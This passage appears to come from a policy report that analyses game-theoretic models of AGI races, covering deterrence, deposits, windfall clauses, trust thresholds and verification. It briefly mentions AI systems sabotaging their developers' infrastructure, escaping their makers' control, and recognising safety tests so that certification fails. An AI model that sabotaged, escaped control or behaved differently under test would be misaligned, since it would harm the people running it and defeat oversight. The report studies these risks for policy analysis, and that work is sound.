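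The risk may also differ between the two sides. Tan shows that a contender who believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and this "saviour premium" does grow with D.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Tan uses nuclear deterrence to explain why a shared catastrophe fails to restrain anyone. A country considering a first strike in the Cold War expected retaliation if the strike failed to destroy the enemy's arsenal. A country that did not strike expected to survive. The value of waiting was therefore about zero, and the expected cost of retaliation fell only on the side that attacked. In Tan's formula the prize needed to justify a first strike is:

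(I + qD) / (1 − q)

Here q is the probability that the strike fails and D is the loss from retaliation. This is the same expression as the break-even threshold above, so the same numbers again give 262.5. If the strike had a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 9,100 (own arithmetic). The threat of retaliation therefore deters a strike, and does so more strongly when the war would be worse.

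Tan, writing about AGI, argues as Ash does that the loser could not retaliate. Tan adds that a failed deployment would ruin both sides whichever one was responsible, so neither side can protect itself by waiting.

Tan's nuclear and AGI cases differ in the value of r. The nuclear rival does not attack a country that waits (r = 0), while the AGI rival deploys whatever the other side does (r = 1). Neither value is quite right. During the Cold War each side worried that the other might strike first in a crisis, which is why strategists cared about crisis stability, and AGI rivals are unlikely to be completely certain of each other. The important difference is that a nuclear power could lower r by threatening to retaliate, while a country without AGI may have no equivalent threat after its rival has succeeded and would have to influence the rival beforehand.

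### Which losses are really shared

The cancellation applies only to losses that a contender would suffer whoever caused the catastrophe. Extinction is entirely a loss of that kind, but the harm from other failures is less evenly spread. An AI system that sabotaged its developer's computers, or shut down the power grid of the country that deployed it, would hurt that developer or country far more than the rival.

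Suppose the average loss of 1,000 includes an amount X that falls only on whoever deployed the system. The preemption threshold then rises from I / (1 − q) to (I + qX) / (1 − q). With V at 100, a contender stops wanting to go first once X exceeds 350, about a third of the total (own arithmetic). So a contender who believes it would bear most of the loss from the most likely accidents has reason to be careful, even if the rival is certain to go ahead.

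This helps least with the worst outcomes. Extinction can make up most of D even when it is the rarer outcome, as in the previous section's example. An analyst who justifies a large D by pointing to extinction is relying on a loss that cancels out. Analysts should therefore estimate the harm that falls on everybody separately from the additional harm to the side that made the mistake.

Benefits can cancel for the same reason. If safe AGI would bring medical cures to both countries whoever built it, those cures would be no reason to go first. Only the part of the prize that the loser would miss creates pressure to race. Leaders who cite cures as a reason to beat a rival need to explain why the rival's AGI wouldn't deliver them.

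### When contenders choose how much risk to take

Tan treats the risk at deployment as fixed and asks who deploys first. Real developers also choose how careful to be, and a developer in the lead can change the danger to everyone, including itself, by taking more or less care.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) starts from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a level of capability and gives up some speed for safety. The team with the most speed left over wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster depends on the winner's safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by a number called enmity, or 1 if the result is higher. Enmity measures how bad a rival's win is compared with a disaster, so an enmity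 of 0.4 means that losing to the rival is 40% as bad.

In this report's notation, enmity is (V + L) / (V + D). If V and L are both 10 and D is 90, enmity is 0.2, and a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If D rises to 190, enmity falls to 0.1 and the same team chooses full safety (own arithmetic). As in Tan's model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, but here it affects behaviour because the leading team can reduce its probability.

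Polborn's model gives a similar result through a different mechanism. Each contender chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, for instance by limiting what an AI may do without human approval. Looser restrictions make a system more competitive and more dangerous. All the systems are in use at once, and the least restricted one determines the chance of a catastrophe.

A contender with tighter restrictions than its rival therefore gains no safety from the difference. The rival's system already determines the risk of catastrophe, so the more careful contender can loosen its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without adding risk. All contenders end up with the same restrictions as a result. The contender with the loosest restrictions does face a trade-off, because loosening them further makes a catastrophe more likely.

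How far the restrictions loosen depends on the most reckless contender, meaning the one who values victory most relative to survival. The others match it even if they are far more frightened. It also depends on how much a small technical edge matters. In the version with a weak edge, a system with 10% looser restrictions than its single rival wins about 57% of the time. In the version with a strong edge it wins about 95% of the time. Polborn also works through a case in which danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. His formula for it gives these chances of catastrophe with two contenders (own arithmetic):

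| Value of winning to the most reckless contender | Weak edge | Strong edge |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as large as the catastrophe | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| A hundredth as large as the catastrophe | 0.7% | 6.9% |

Polborn measures the value of winning relative to losing to a rival who keeps control, so the measure covers both V and L. Contenders are more cautious when the catastrophe would be worse, roughly in proportion. But Polborn shows that if a small edge is decisive enough, everyone drops all restrictions, however little they value winning. The figures also describe only the safest stable outcome. A race in which everyone is as reckless as possible is always stable too, because no single contender can reduce the danger by holding back. Polborn notes that contenders would avoid that outcome if they moved one after another, since each could see what earlier ones had done.

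### Racing at a loss when there are many firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" and delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

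In their model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. This is much like Tan's suicide region, except that here the number of competitors produces it. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would also affect firms outside the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

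More resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. Extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms put some of the resources into safety, but can make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power might therefore help in a market with many firms and do harm in one with few.

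Polborn's 2025 and 2026 papers seem to disagree about competition. In the 2025 model, two contenders is the worst number, because a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to beat several rivals than one. In the 2026 model, more firms mean more danger, because each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. The results differ because tight restrictions don't directly use up resources in the 2025 model, while safety in the 2026 model uses resources that could have gone into speed. The 2026 model looks closer to the situation of frontier companies, since computing power they use for testing is not available for training. Neither model is much help in predicting how two governments would behave.

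The most hopeful result in the 2026 paper, as UChicago Harris explains it, is that if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off. This contradicts the assumption that the rival's behaviour is fixed. In the earlier formula, a commitment is valuable if it lowers r. With V at 100 and D at 1,000, a contender that expects its rival to deploy with a probability of 0.9 gets −180 by holding back and −130 by deploying. If a public commitment lowered that probability to 0.5, holding back would be worth −100 (own arithmetic).

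A firm's promise to slow down must be convincing, because its rivals have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly abandon that promise. A firm that slowed down while its rivals carried on would make its own position worse.

### Making the loss private again

If the problem is that whoever causes the catastrophe loses no more than anyone else, one remedy is to add a financial penalty. Tan proposes that a regulator require contenders to put up a large sum before deploying AGI, either in escrow with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. A catastrophe bond is a security whose buyers normally lose their money if a specified disaster happens, such as an earthquake above a certain strength. The contender gets its money back if the deployment proves safe.

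The deposit enters only the deploying side's payoff, so it does not cancel. Tan finds that it must equal 2D to raise the preemption threshold to the social planner's, because the leader's own loss of D drops out of its decision and the deposit has to account for both sides' losses. In the example, a deposit of 2,000 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 512.5.

A deposit of this size does not stop contenders from deploying at a loss to themselves. With V at 600, the leader would expect to lose 130 by deploying, counting the deposit it might forfeit, and would still prefer that to losing 200 by being beaten. But the two sides together would gain 70, because a forfeited deposit goes to somebody else (own arithmetic). The deposit removes the difference between what is good for the leader and what is good for both.

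Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin and suggests that the rule would be most useful for severe but survivable failures, where D is finite. A smaller deposit would still narrow the suicide region. The deposit needed to remove the advantage of going first depends on V as well as D. If the prize is worth 100 in the example, 350 is enough. That is still three and a half times the value of winning, and it is hard to see who would lend a company that much for this purpose.

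The required deposit also depends on when it is forfeited, which Tan treats inconsistently. In the description, a contender forfeits the deposit by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, the contender loses it only if the system turns out to be misaligned. If the forfeit were certain, the deposit would have to be only 2qD, which is 400 in the example. Penalizing the missing certificate therefore requires a smaller deposit, and it is also more practical because no court could collect the money after an extinction.

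Certification is also difficult, because the most advanced systems can often recognise a test. Two governments racing each other also have no regulator above them to hold the deposits. If only one side had to post a deposit, the other could go ahead, and r would stay high.

Tan concedes that a leader could rationally give up the deposit in exchange for total strategic dominance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that this worry is realistic, arguing that frontier AI companies should be seen as rational actors who believe that winning the race means deciding humanity's fate. Competition gives these companies good reason to prevent many ordinary accidents, since safety is often hard to separate from product quality. Research into rare catastrophes brings no comparable reward, and the paper argues that companies neglect it. Liability would probably work best on the accidents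 that companies already have some reason to prevent.

### Sharing the prize

The other remedy is to make losing less painful. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither gains anything by going first, and the cost of deploying gives each a reason to let the other do it. Tan calculates the loser's share at which the preemption threshold reaches the social planner's:

qD / (I + 2qD)

In the example, the required share is 0.49. At that share the suicide region also disappears, because the leader and the loser both expect zero at the threshold. The required share rises with D, from 0.40 when D is 100 towards a limit of one half, so for any serious catastrophe it is close to an equal split. If V is known to be 100, a share of 0.44 is enough to remove the incentive to go first (own arithmetic).

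Tan points to a windfall clause as a way of arranging this. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, under which AI developers would promise in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinarily large profits to good causes. Because the money goes to those causes and not directly to the loser, a rival benefits only as far as it approves of them, which Bova and colleagues build into their model.

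They also find that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. For example, two firms might regard losing to each other as 80% as bad as a disaster, with capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. On a scale where a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, racing gives them a 21% chance of a safe outcome and an expected payoff of about 0.13 each. If both pledge the entire prize to causes whose success they consider 40% as bad as a disaster, neither has a reason to race, so both choose full safety and each expects 0.6 (own arithmetic). A firm that disliked the causes almost as much as a disaster would refuse the pledge.

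Firms might hesitate to sign unless their competitors do too. Bova and colleagues borrow a solution from assurance contracts, in which a promise takes effect only when everyone has signed. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead.

The promise may be hard to enforce after the race is won, because the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that firms have a strong incentive to find a credible way of committing themselves, but firms may not find one. The problem is worse for governments, because a state with the decisive military advantage that supporters of racing expect could ignore a treaty without much fear of the consequences.

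Money may also be the wrong thing to share. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided, as profits and market shares can, but security is much harder to divide. Suppose that V and L are both 100 in the example and the sides agree to split the prize equally. Going first is still worth 70 more than being beaten, because the loser gets half the money but remains at the winner's mercy. The winner would have to hand over about 94% of the prize to make losing equally acceptable (own arithmetic). A windfall clause could plausibly calm a race between companies that mostly want profits, but two governments that fear each other would need assurances about how the winner would use its power.

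## Finding when mutual restraint can hold

The size of the catastrophe matters again once a contender believes that its rival might hold back. How strong that belief must be depends on the payoffs. The simplest published set of payoffs comes from Abraham and colleagues at RAND. Trust here means the probability that the rival holds back.

### The RAND model

Two countries each choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. One of them will reach AGI first and receive A. The other will receive a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both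 suffer a shared loss, c, when AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues include loss of control, misuse and instability between great powers in c.

Holding back in this model means developing AGI at the baseline pace. This is milder than the restraint in the break-even calculation, where nobody built the system at all.

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and accelerating costs c. If the increase is worth more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is worth less, the game is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

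Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so a shared cost of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 25 produces a coordination game. These are the payoffs for one country (own arithmetic):

| | c = 10 | c = 25 | c = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the rival holds back | 66 | 51 | −84 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 | −100 |
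| It holds back, the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 | −116 |

In the notation used so far, A − B is roughly V + L, and c is roughly D times the extra risk of losing control that comes from accelerating. If accelerating adds 10 percentage points to that risk, a c of 25 implies a D of 250.

Even if both countries hold back, one of them will win, so each still has an even chance of losing. Fear of the rival's victory therefore adds to the temptation to race, unlike in the break-even formula. If losing the race meant a loss of 100 instead of a gain of 20, the gain from accelerating would rise to 40, and a c of 25 would no longer prevent a prisoner's dilemma.

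### How much trust restraint takes

A country that holds back gives up 16 whatever its rival does. In return it avoids c, but only if the rival also holds back. Restraint is therefore the better choice when the trust multiplied by c is at least 16. In general, the trust required is:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

Abraham and colleagues do not state this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs. It is 0.64 when c is 25 and 0.10 when c is 160. When c is 10, it is 1.6, which no probability can reach. A country that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance at 50%, should hold back only if c is at least 32, twice the gain from accelerating.

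A greater shared danger lowers the trust required but never brings it to zero. Even when c is 1,600, a country should accelerate if it thinks its rival has less than a 1% chance of holding back. When trust is zero, c has no effect on the choice, which is Tan's cancellation result.

The same method applies to the earlier example in which restraint meant that nobody built, with V = 10, D = 90 and a risk of 0.20. With L at 10, a side should hold back if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. With L at 100, the threshold rises to about 81% (own arithmetic). Restraint can still hold when the sides fear being left behind, but it requires much more trust.

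Abraham and colleagues apply the full cost c if even one country accelerates, including when the slower country wins, so joining a race already under way adds no danger. If the cost instead arises only when the winner accelerated, the trust required at a c of 25 rises to 85%, because a lone racer now has some chance of avoiding the cost. But once c exceeds about 53, a country does better to hold back even if its rival is certain to accelerate, since it keeps a 30% chance of finishing first with a safer system (own arithmetic). Trust can therefore become unnecessary if a careful country has a real chance of winning and its care would make the outcome safer.

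### When the countries choose again and again

A market trader is usually more honest with regular customers than with tourists, because a regular who feels cheated can shop elsewhere next week. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the players value the future enough and do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

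In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, the two countries each choose a pace every round, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, both collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. They agree to hold back, and if one accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

Suppose for now that the interim returns are the same at either pace. A country that cheats then has a head start for only one round before its rival responds. If the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is 10%, that head start is worth 1.6 on average, a tenth of the original 16. Both countries still incur c in the end, because both are now accelerating. At a c of 10, restraint could not hold when the countries chose only once, but it can hold here if the chance of AGI arriving per round is below 62.5% (own arithmetic).

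The threat of punishment is weaker here than in most repeated dealings because AGI arrives only once. If one side's dash for AGI succeeds in the first round, the rival has no later round in which to respond.

The head start also lasts longer if the rival is slow to notice. At a c of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, restraint can hold even if the rival's response is delayed by up to nine rounds. At a 50% chance per round, it can hold with a delay of only one round (own arithmetic). A monitoring system that is fast enough while AGI is far off may be much too slow once AGI is close.

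Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI constant across rounds but note that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If it rises in a way both countries can foresee, restraint breaks down when c is 10. Both countries know that a dash will eventually be worthwhile, so they expect to accelerate at that point. Threatening to accelerate in response to cheating then does little to deter it, because the rival would accelerate anyway. When c is 25, restraint holds because it is stable even in the last round. Repeated interaction is therefore a less reliable basis for restraint than a large shared danger.

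Interim returns can strengthen or weaken restraint. Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is unlikely in any given round, restraint can last if it yields higher interim returns than a mutual race. That condition seems doubtful for AI, where faster development usually brings new products to market sooner. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns. If each country loses 3 per round by holding back, it can expect to lose 27 in total, and both would prefer a mutual race to restraint even at a c of 25 (own arithmetic).

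### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power very suddenly. Otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. But control would also be hardest during a sudden leap, and a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it escaped. They take no position on how likely an escape is.

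In the formula, a sudden leap raises both c and A − B, the gap between winning and losing. If both rise tenfold, the trust required does not change, so Katzke and Futerman's case against racing works only if c rises far enough relative to the gap. With x at 0.3, and haste adding 10 percentage points to the risk, D must be more than twice the gap for restraint to be possible. If haste adds 20 points, D must be larger than the gap (own arithmetic). An official who considers foreign domination as bad as extinction would see a gap at least as large as D, and could accept everything Katzke and Futerman say about sudden leaps and still face a prisoner's dilemma.

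They also rely on risks other than misalignment. They expect a rival to consider attacking a project that threatened its survival, unless it was unaware of the stakes, could not detect the project, or believed it could win the race itself. The last exception does little to reassure a state that wants to race, because it might lose to a rival that could win. They also argue that even a controlled superintelligence would concentrate power enough that it would probably undermine American democracy. The danger of war raises c, and the damage to democracy lowers A for a country that values its democracy. With these costs included, their claim that the contest is a trust dilemma looks plausible, but only part of its support comes from the risk of losing control.

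Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing a payoff table in stages. They start from the view of those who favour racing, then allow for the dangers of a race, then for doubts that the winner would dominate the loser, and finally for the benefits of cooperation. The last column applies the same reasoning about trust to their numbers (own arithmetic):

| Stage | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust required |
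|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Impossible |
| Dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| Doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so 33% is not an estimate. The order is still informative. Their arguments about danger do not end the prisoner's dilemma, and even if their doubts about dominance are right, each side would have to be certain of the other's restraint before holding back. Holding back becomes a practical choice when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they argue that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. But this assumes that cooperation would work, which a suspicious government would doubt.

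Their argument about how one side's conduct affects the other's is stronger. A country that races convinces its rival that it must race too, which lowers the rival's trust and may start the race the first country feared. They argued in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many frontier models. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, American officials who assume that China is certain to race trust it too little.

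### Aschenbrenner's objection

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any agreement to hold back would break down because either side could too easily dash to superintelligence, and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

If a dash is easy, x is close to zero, because a country that kept to the agreement would have almost no chance of finishing first. In the example, this raises the gain from accelerating from 16 to 40. Restraint then becomes impossible when c is 25, but requires only 25% trust when c is 160. Even if a lone dash is certain to win, restraint can hold whenever c is more than half of A − B (own arithmetic). An easy dash therefore does not show that every agreement must fail. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires the gap between winning and losing to be very large relative to the shared danger. He thinks the gap is enormous, but Katzke and Futerman would reply that the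 same assumption makes the danger enormous too.

His objection is stronger in the repeated version. If AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly, AGI or superintelligence could arrive within a round or two of the dash, before anyone could respond. The threat of punishment would then do little to deter a dash, and restraint would depend on c being large and each side already trusting the other.

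Penalising a country that accelerates while its rival holds back could make a dash less attractive. At a c of 25, a penalty of 15 lowers the trust required from 64% to 40% (own arithmetic). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that there are few concrete proposals likely to change the behaviour of major powers. Sanctions would also have to take effect before the dash succeeded.

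### What verification has to show

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "verification" for methods of checking whether a party is keeping its obligations. Verification affects the choice by raising trust, whereas enforcement changes the payoffs for a party that breaks its obligations.

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) assumes that an audit catches a cheating developer 80% of the time. If audits never accuse an honest country, a government that starts with 30% trust in its rival should have 68% trust after the rival passes one audit, which is enough for restraint at a c of 25. A government that starts with 20% trust should reach only 56% and would still accelerate (own arithmetic). A second clean audit, if independent of the first, would raise its trust to 86%. However, a rival cheating at a secret site could pass any number of inspections at its declared sites.

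Inspectors therefore have to show both that known projects comply and that no large undeclared project exists. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy, and they say verification has worked in the past under those conditions. The first condition is questionable as long as companies train their most advanced models in the same data centres they use for commercial products. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that frontier development may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor, but that better algorithms could make smaller and less visible projects more capable.

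A clean audit also shows only what the rival has done so far. A government deciding whether to hold back next month needs to know that it would notice a dash by the rival in time to respond, and it has less time to do so as the chance of AGI rises.

Monitoring can reveal secrets too, which gives honest countries a reason to refuse it. Young proposes that developers register the design and computing budget of every major training run in advance, using cryptographic records that they cannot alter. Developers could then prove that a run stayed within its limits without disclosing its details. Violations would trigger automatic penalties within 72 hours, including loss of access to a shared pool of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

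Young claims that cooperation is stable under such a scheme if the participants are patient enough and the penalties severe enough. The proof is weaker than the proposal because it applies a theorem for perfect monitoring to a model in which audits miss a fifth of cheats. The contest in that model also continues forever, so it leaves out the possibility that makes a dash tempting in the RAND model, that a participant reaches AGI and escapes the penalties.

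Each country must also know that its rival trusts it. Suppose the United States is willing to hold back, but thinks Chinese officials see only a 30% chance of that. At a c of 25, American officials should expect China to accelerate, so they should accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues want mechanisms that create common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the facts and know that the other knows them. Only openly shared evidence can raise both governments' trust, since secret intelligence can raise it for only one.

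### A dash near the finish

Tan warns that perfect monitoring could make a race more stable early on but less stable near the end. A leader who can see that its rival is years away from a usable system can wait for safer technology. But if the side that is behind sees that its rival is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. In the RAND formula, that side's trust has fallen almost to zero, so no value of c would restrain it. Monitoring may also let both sides foresee when a dash will become worthwhile, and repeated restraint unravels when they can foresee this.

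The danger depends on what the agreement allows. In the RAND model, restraint only slows development, so one country eventually gets close to AGI and the other can see this. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to pursue superintelligence at all. If inspectors can confirm that both sides have stopped at an agreed limit, neither will see the other about to build superintelligence. Tan's warning applies mainly to transparency without such a limit.

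Tan proposes combining verification with sharing the prize. If B rose from 20 to 80 in the example, the gain from accelerating would fall to 4, and the trust required at c = 25 would fall from 64% to 16% (own arithmetic). Two governments that mainly feared domination would still do better with a limit on development, set far enough from the finish to give each time to notice a dash and respond.

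## Allowing for a leader, a laggard and different beliefs

The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same abilities and the same fears, but real rivals are rarely evenly matched and may disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A country with a comfortable lead can be cautious without giving up much of its chance of winning, while one that is slightly behind would give up more and is therefore tempted to take risks.

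### How a lead changes the choice

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues include a lead in their model of two states. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it runs a 15% risk of losing control. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, W, so it is worth nothing when W is at its maximum of 1. Each state loses C in a catastrophe.

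The model also needs the capability gap between the two states and a measure of uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas a higher value just reduces the effect of a lead, or a burst of speed, on the chance of winning. With uncertainty at 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth as much as 0.15 of extra capability, so a laggard that is 0.1 behind and races alone has a 62% chance of winning.

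C differs from D because it is measured from a safe loss rather than from a world without the system. When W is 1, C equals (D − L) / (V + L), so C is 4 in the earlier example, where V and L are each 10 and D is 90.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the first, it joins a pause that its rival is keeping. Above the second, it pauses even if its rival races. With u for uncertainty and p for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the thresholds are:

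- To join a pause: W(1 − e^(−0.15/u))p / 0.15 − 1
- To pause alone: 0.85W(e^(0.15/u) − 1)p / 0.15 − 1

With W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, they work out as follows (own arithmetic):

| Gap | Leader joins a pause | Laggard joins a pause | Leader pauses alone | Laggard pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | At any C | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

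Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". When neither state is ahead, both race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption). If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to (Trust). If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). The earlier example, with a C of 4, falls in Trust.

A lead of 0.1 gives the two states different incentives. At a C of 2, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race even if the leader paused, because racing would raise its payoff from 0.27 to 0.34. The leader does not fear misalignment enough to pause alone, so both race. The leader then expects a payoff of 0.32 and the laggard −0.07, whereas a mutual pause would have given them 0.73 and 0.27.

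When C is 5, the same lead makes restraint easier. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, pauses too. Evenly matched states with the same fear would still need to trust each other to pause.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears once the gap exceeds about 0.13. When the gap is 0.2 and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. The leader accepts a lower chance of winning because it is protecting itself from its own system as well as the laggard's.

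These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. For level states, raising uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 2.2. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave correspondingly less speed, they would be 2.9 and 5.2 (own arithmetic). In a milder race, a catastrophe must therefore be worse before a mutual pause can hold, but a state that fears catastrophe gives up less by pausing alone.

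### What a pause means in this model

Roussel and colleagues present their result as support for a moratorium. They cite the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. But in their model, when both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk. Their pause is closer to an agreement to develop slowly and carefully than to a ban.

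The difference matters most when one side is ahead. A leader with an 88% chance of winning safely has strong reason to favor such a pause, while a laggard with a 12% chance has little. Suppose instead that a pause stopped both sides, that each valued the resulting standstill at 0.5, and that a state that broke it was certain to finish first. Breaking the standstill would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the standstill would hold if C were above 2.3, whoever was ahead (own arithmetic). A laggard would do better under this standstill than under the pause in the model, and a leader would do worse. A government that is ahead may therefore want a slowdown that keeps its lead, while its rival would accept only a full stop.

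### When nobody is sure who is ahead

The two states in this model know the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues guess that a pause would be easier to keep if they didn't. That idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Bova and colleagues built their windfall clause on the version of the 2013 model in which teams know each other's capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's, not even their own.

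Disaster is worth zero in all three versions. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a rival's victory is exactly as bad as a disaster. C adds the possibility, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out, that disaster is worse than a rival's victory even for such bitter rivals. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit.

The table gives the chance of disaster when capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, so that ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution (own arithmetic from their formulas):

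| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about the teams' strengths can be a hazard. A team that knows nothing about its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but it knows that doing so would add danger. If it learns that it is weak, gambling looks more attractive. If the teams learn that they are close together, each cuts its safety below the other's to stay in front.

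Teams that know more sometimes run less risk. With enmity at 0.5 and capability between 0 and 0.5, two teams that know everything run a 67% risk, compared with 78% if each knows only its own capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

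Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same payoffs but let luck affect who wins. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness". More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gives up safety more readily if a little extra speed is likely to win the race.

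This changes the result about information. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities both relax if they find they are far apart, and both cut corners if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, decisiveness is 1 divided by uncertainty. Their two main cases have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, giving a decisiveness of 10 and 5, on either side of the switching point. Their guess that ignorance helps a pause may therefore be right in the first case and wrong in the second. This is only suggestive, because the switching point comes from particular values for enmity and capability, and the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can choose any level of safety.

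Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical races. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own arsenal. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. American officials, unable to see the Soviet Union's real position, had believed they were far behind and reacted as a weak team does in the model. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, by contrast, both sides knew they were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme.

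These cases show that the reasoning is plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model. There is only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, and the missile race was partly about how many weapons to build, which is a different decision from how safely to build a new one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's system can cause a disaster. Each side then takes less care, because it alone loses ground by slowing down, while part of the safety depends on its rival. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, states that do not know their own capabilities choose 45% less safety than if only the winner's counted, unless they would otherwise have chosen full safety (own arithmetic). Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's safety, so their thresholds are probably too favourable to a pause if both systems eventually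 run.

### A leader that can stop and wait

States in these models choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background, more slowly than the firms can at top speed. Danger begins when the more capable firm goes beyond what safety research can handle, and it increases with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

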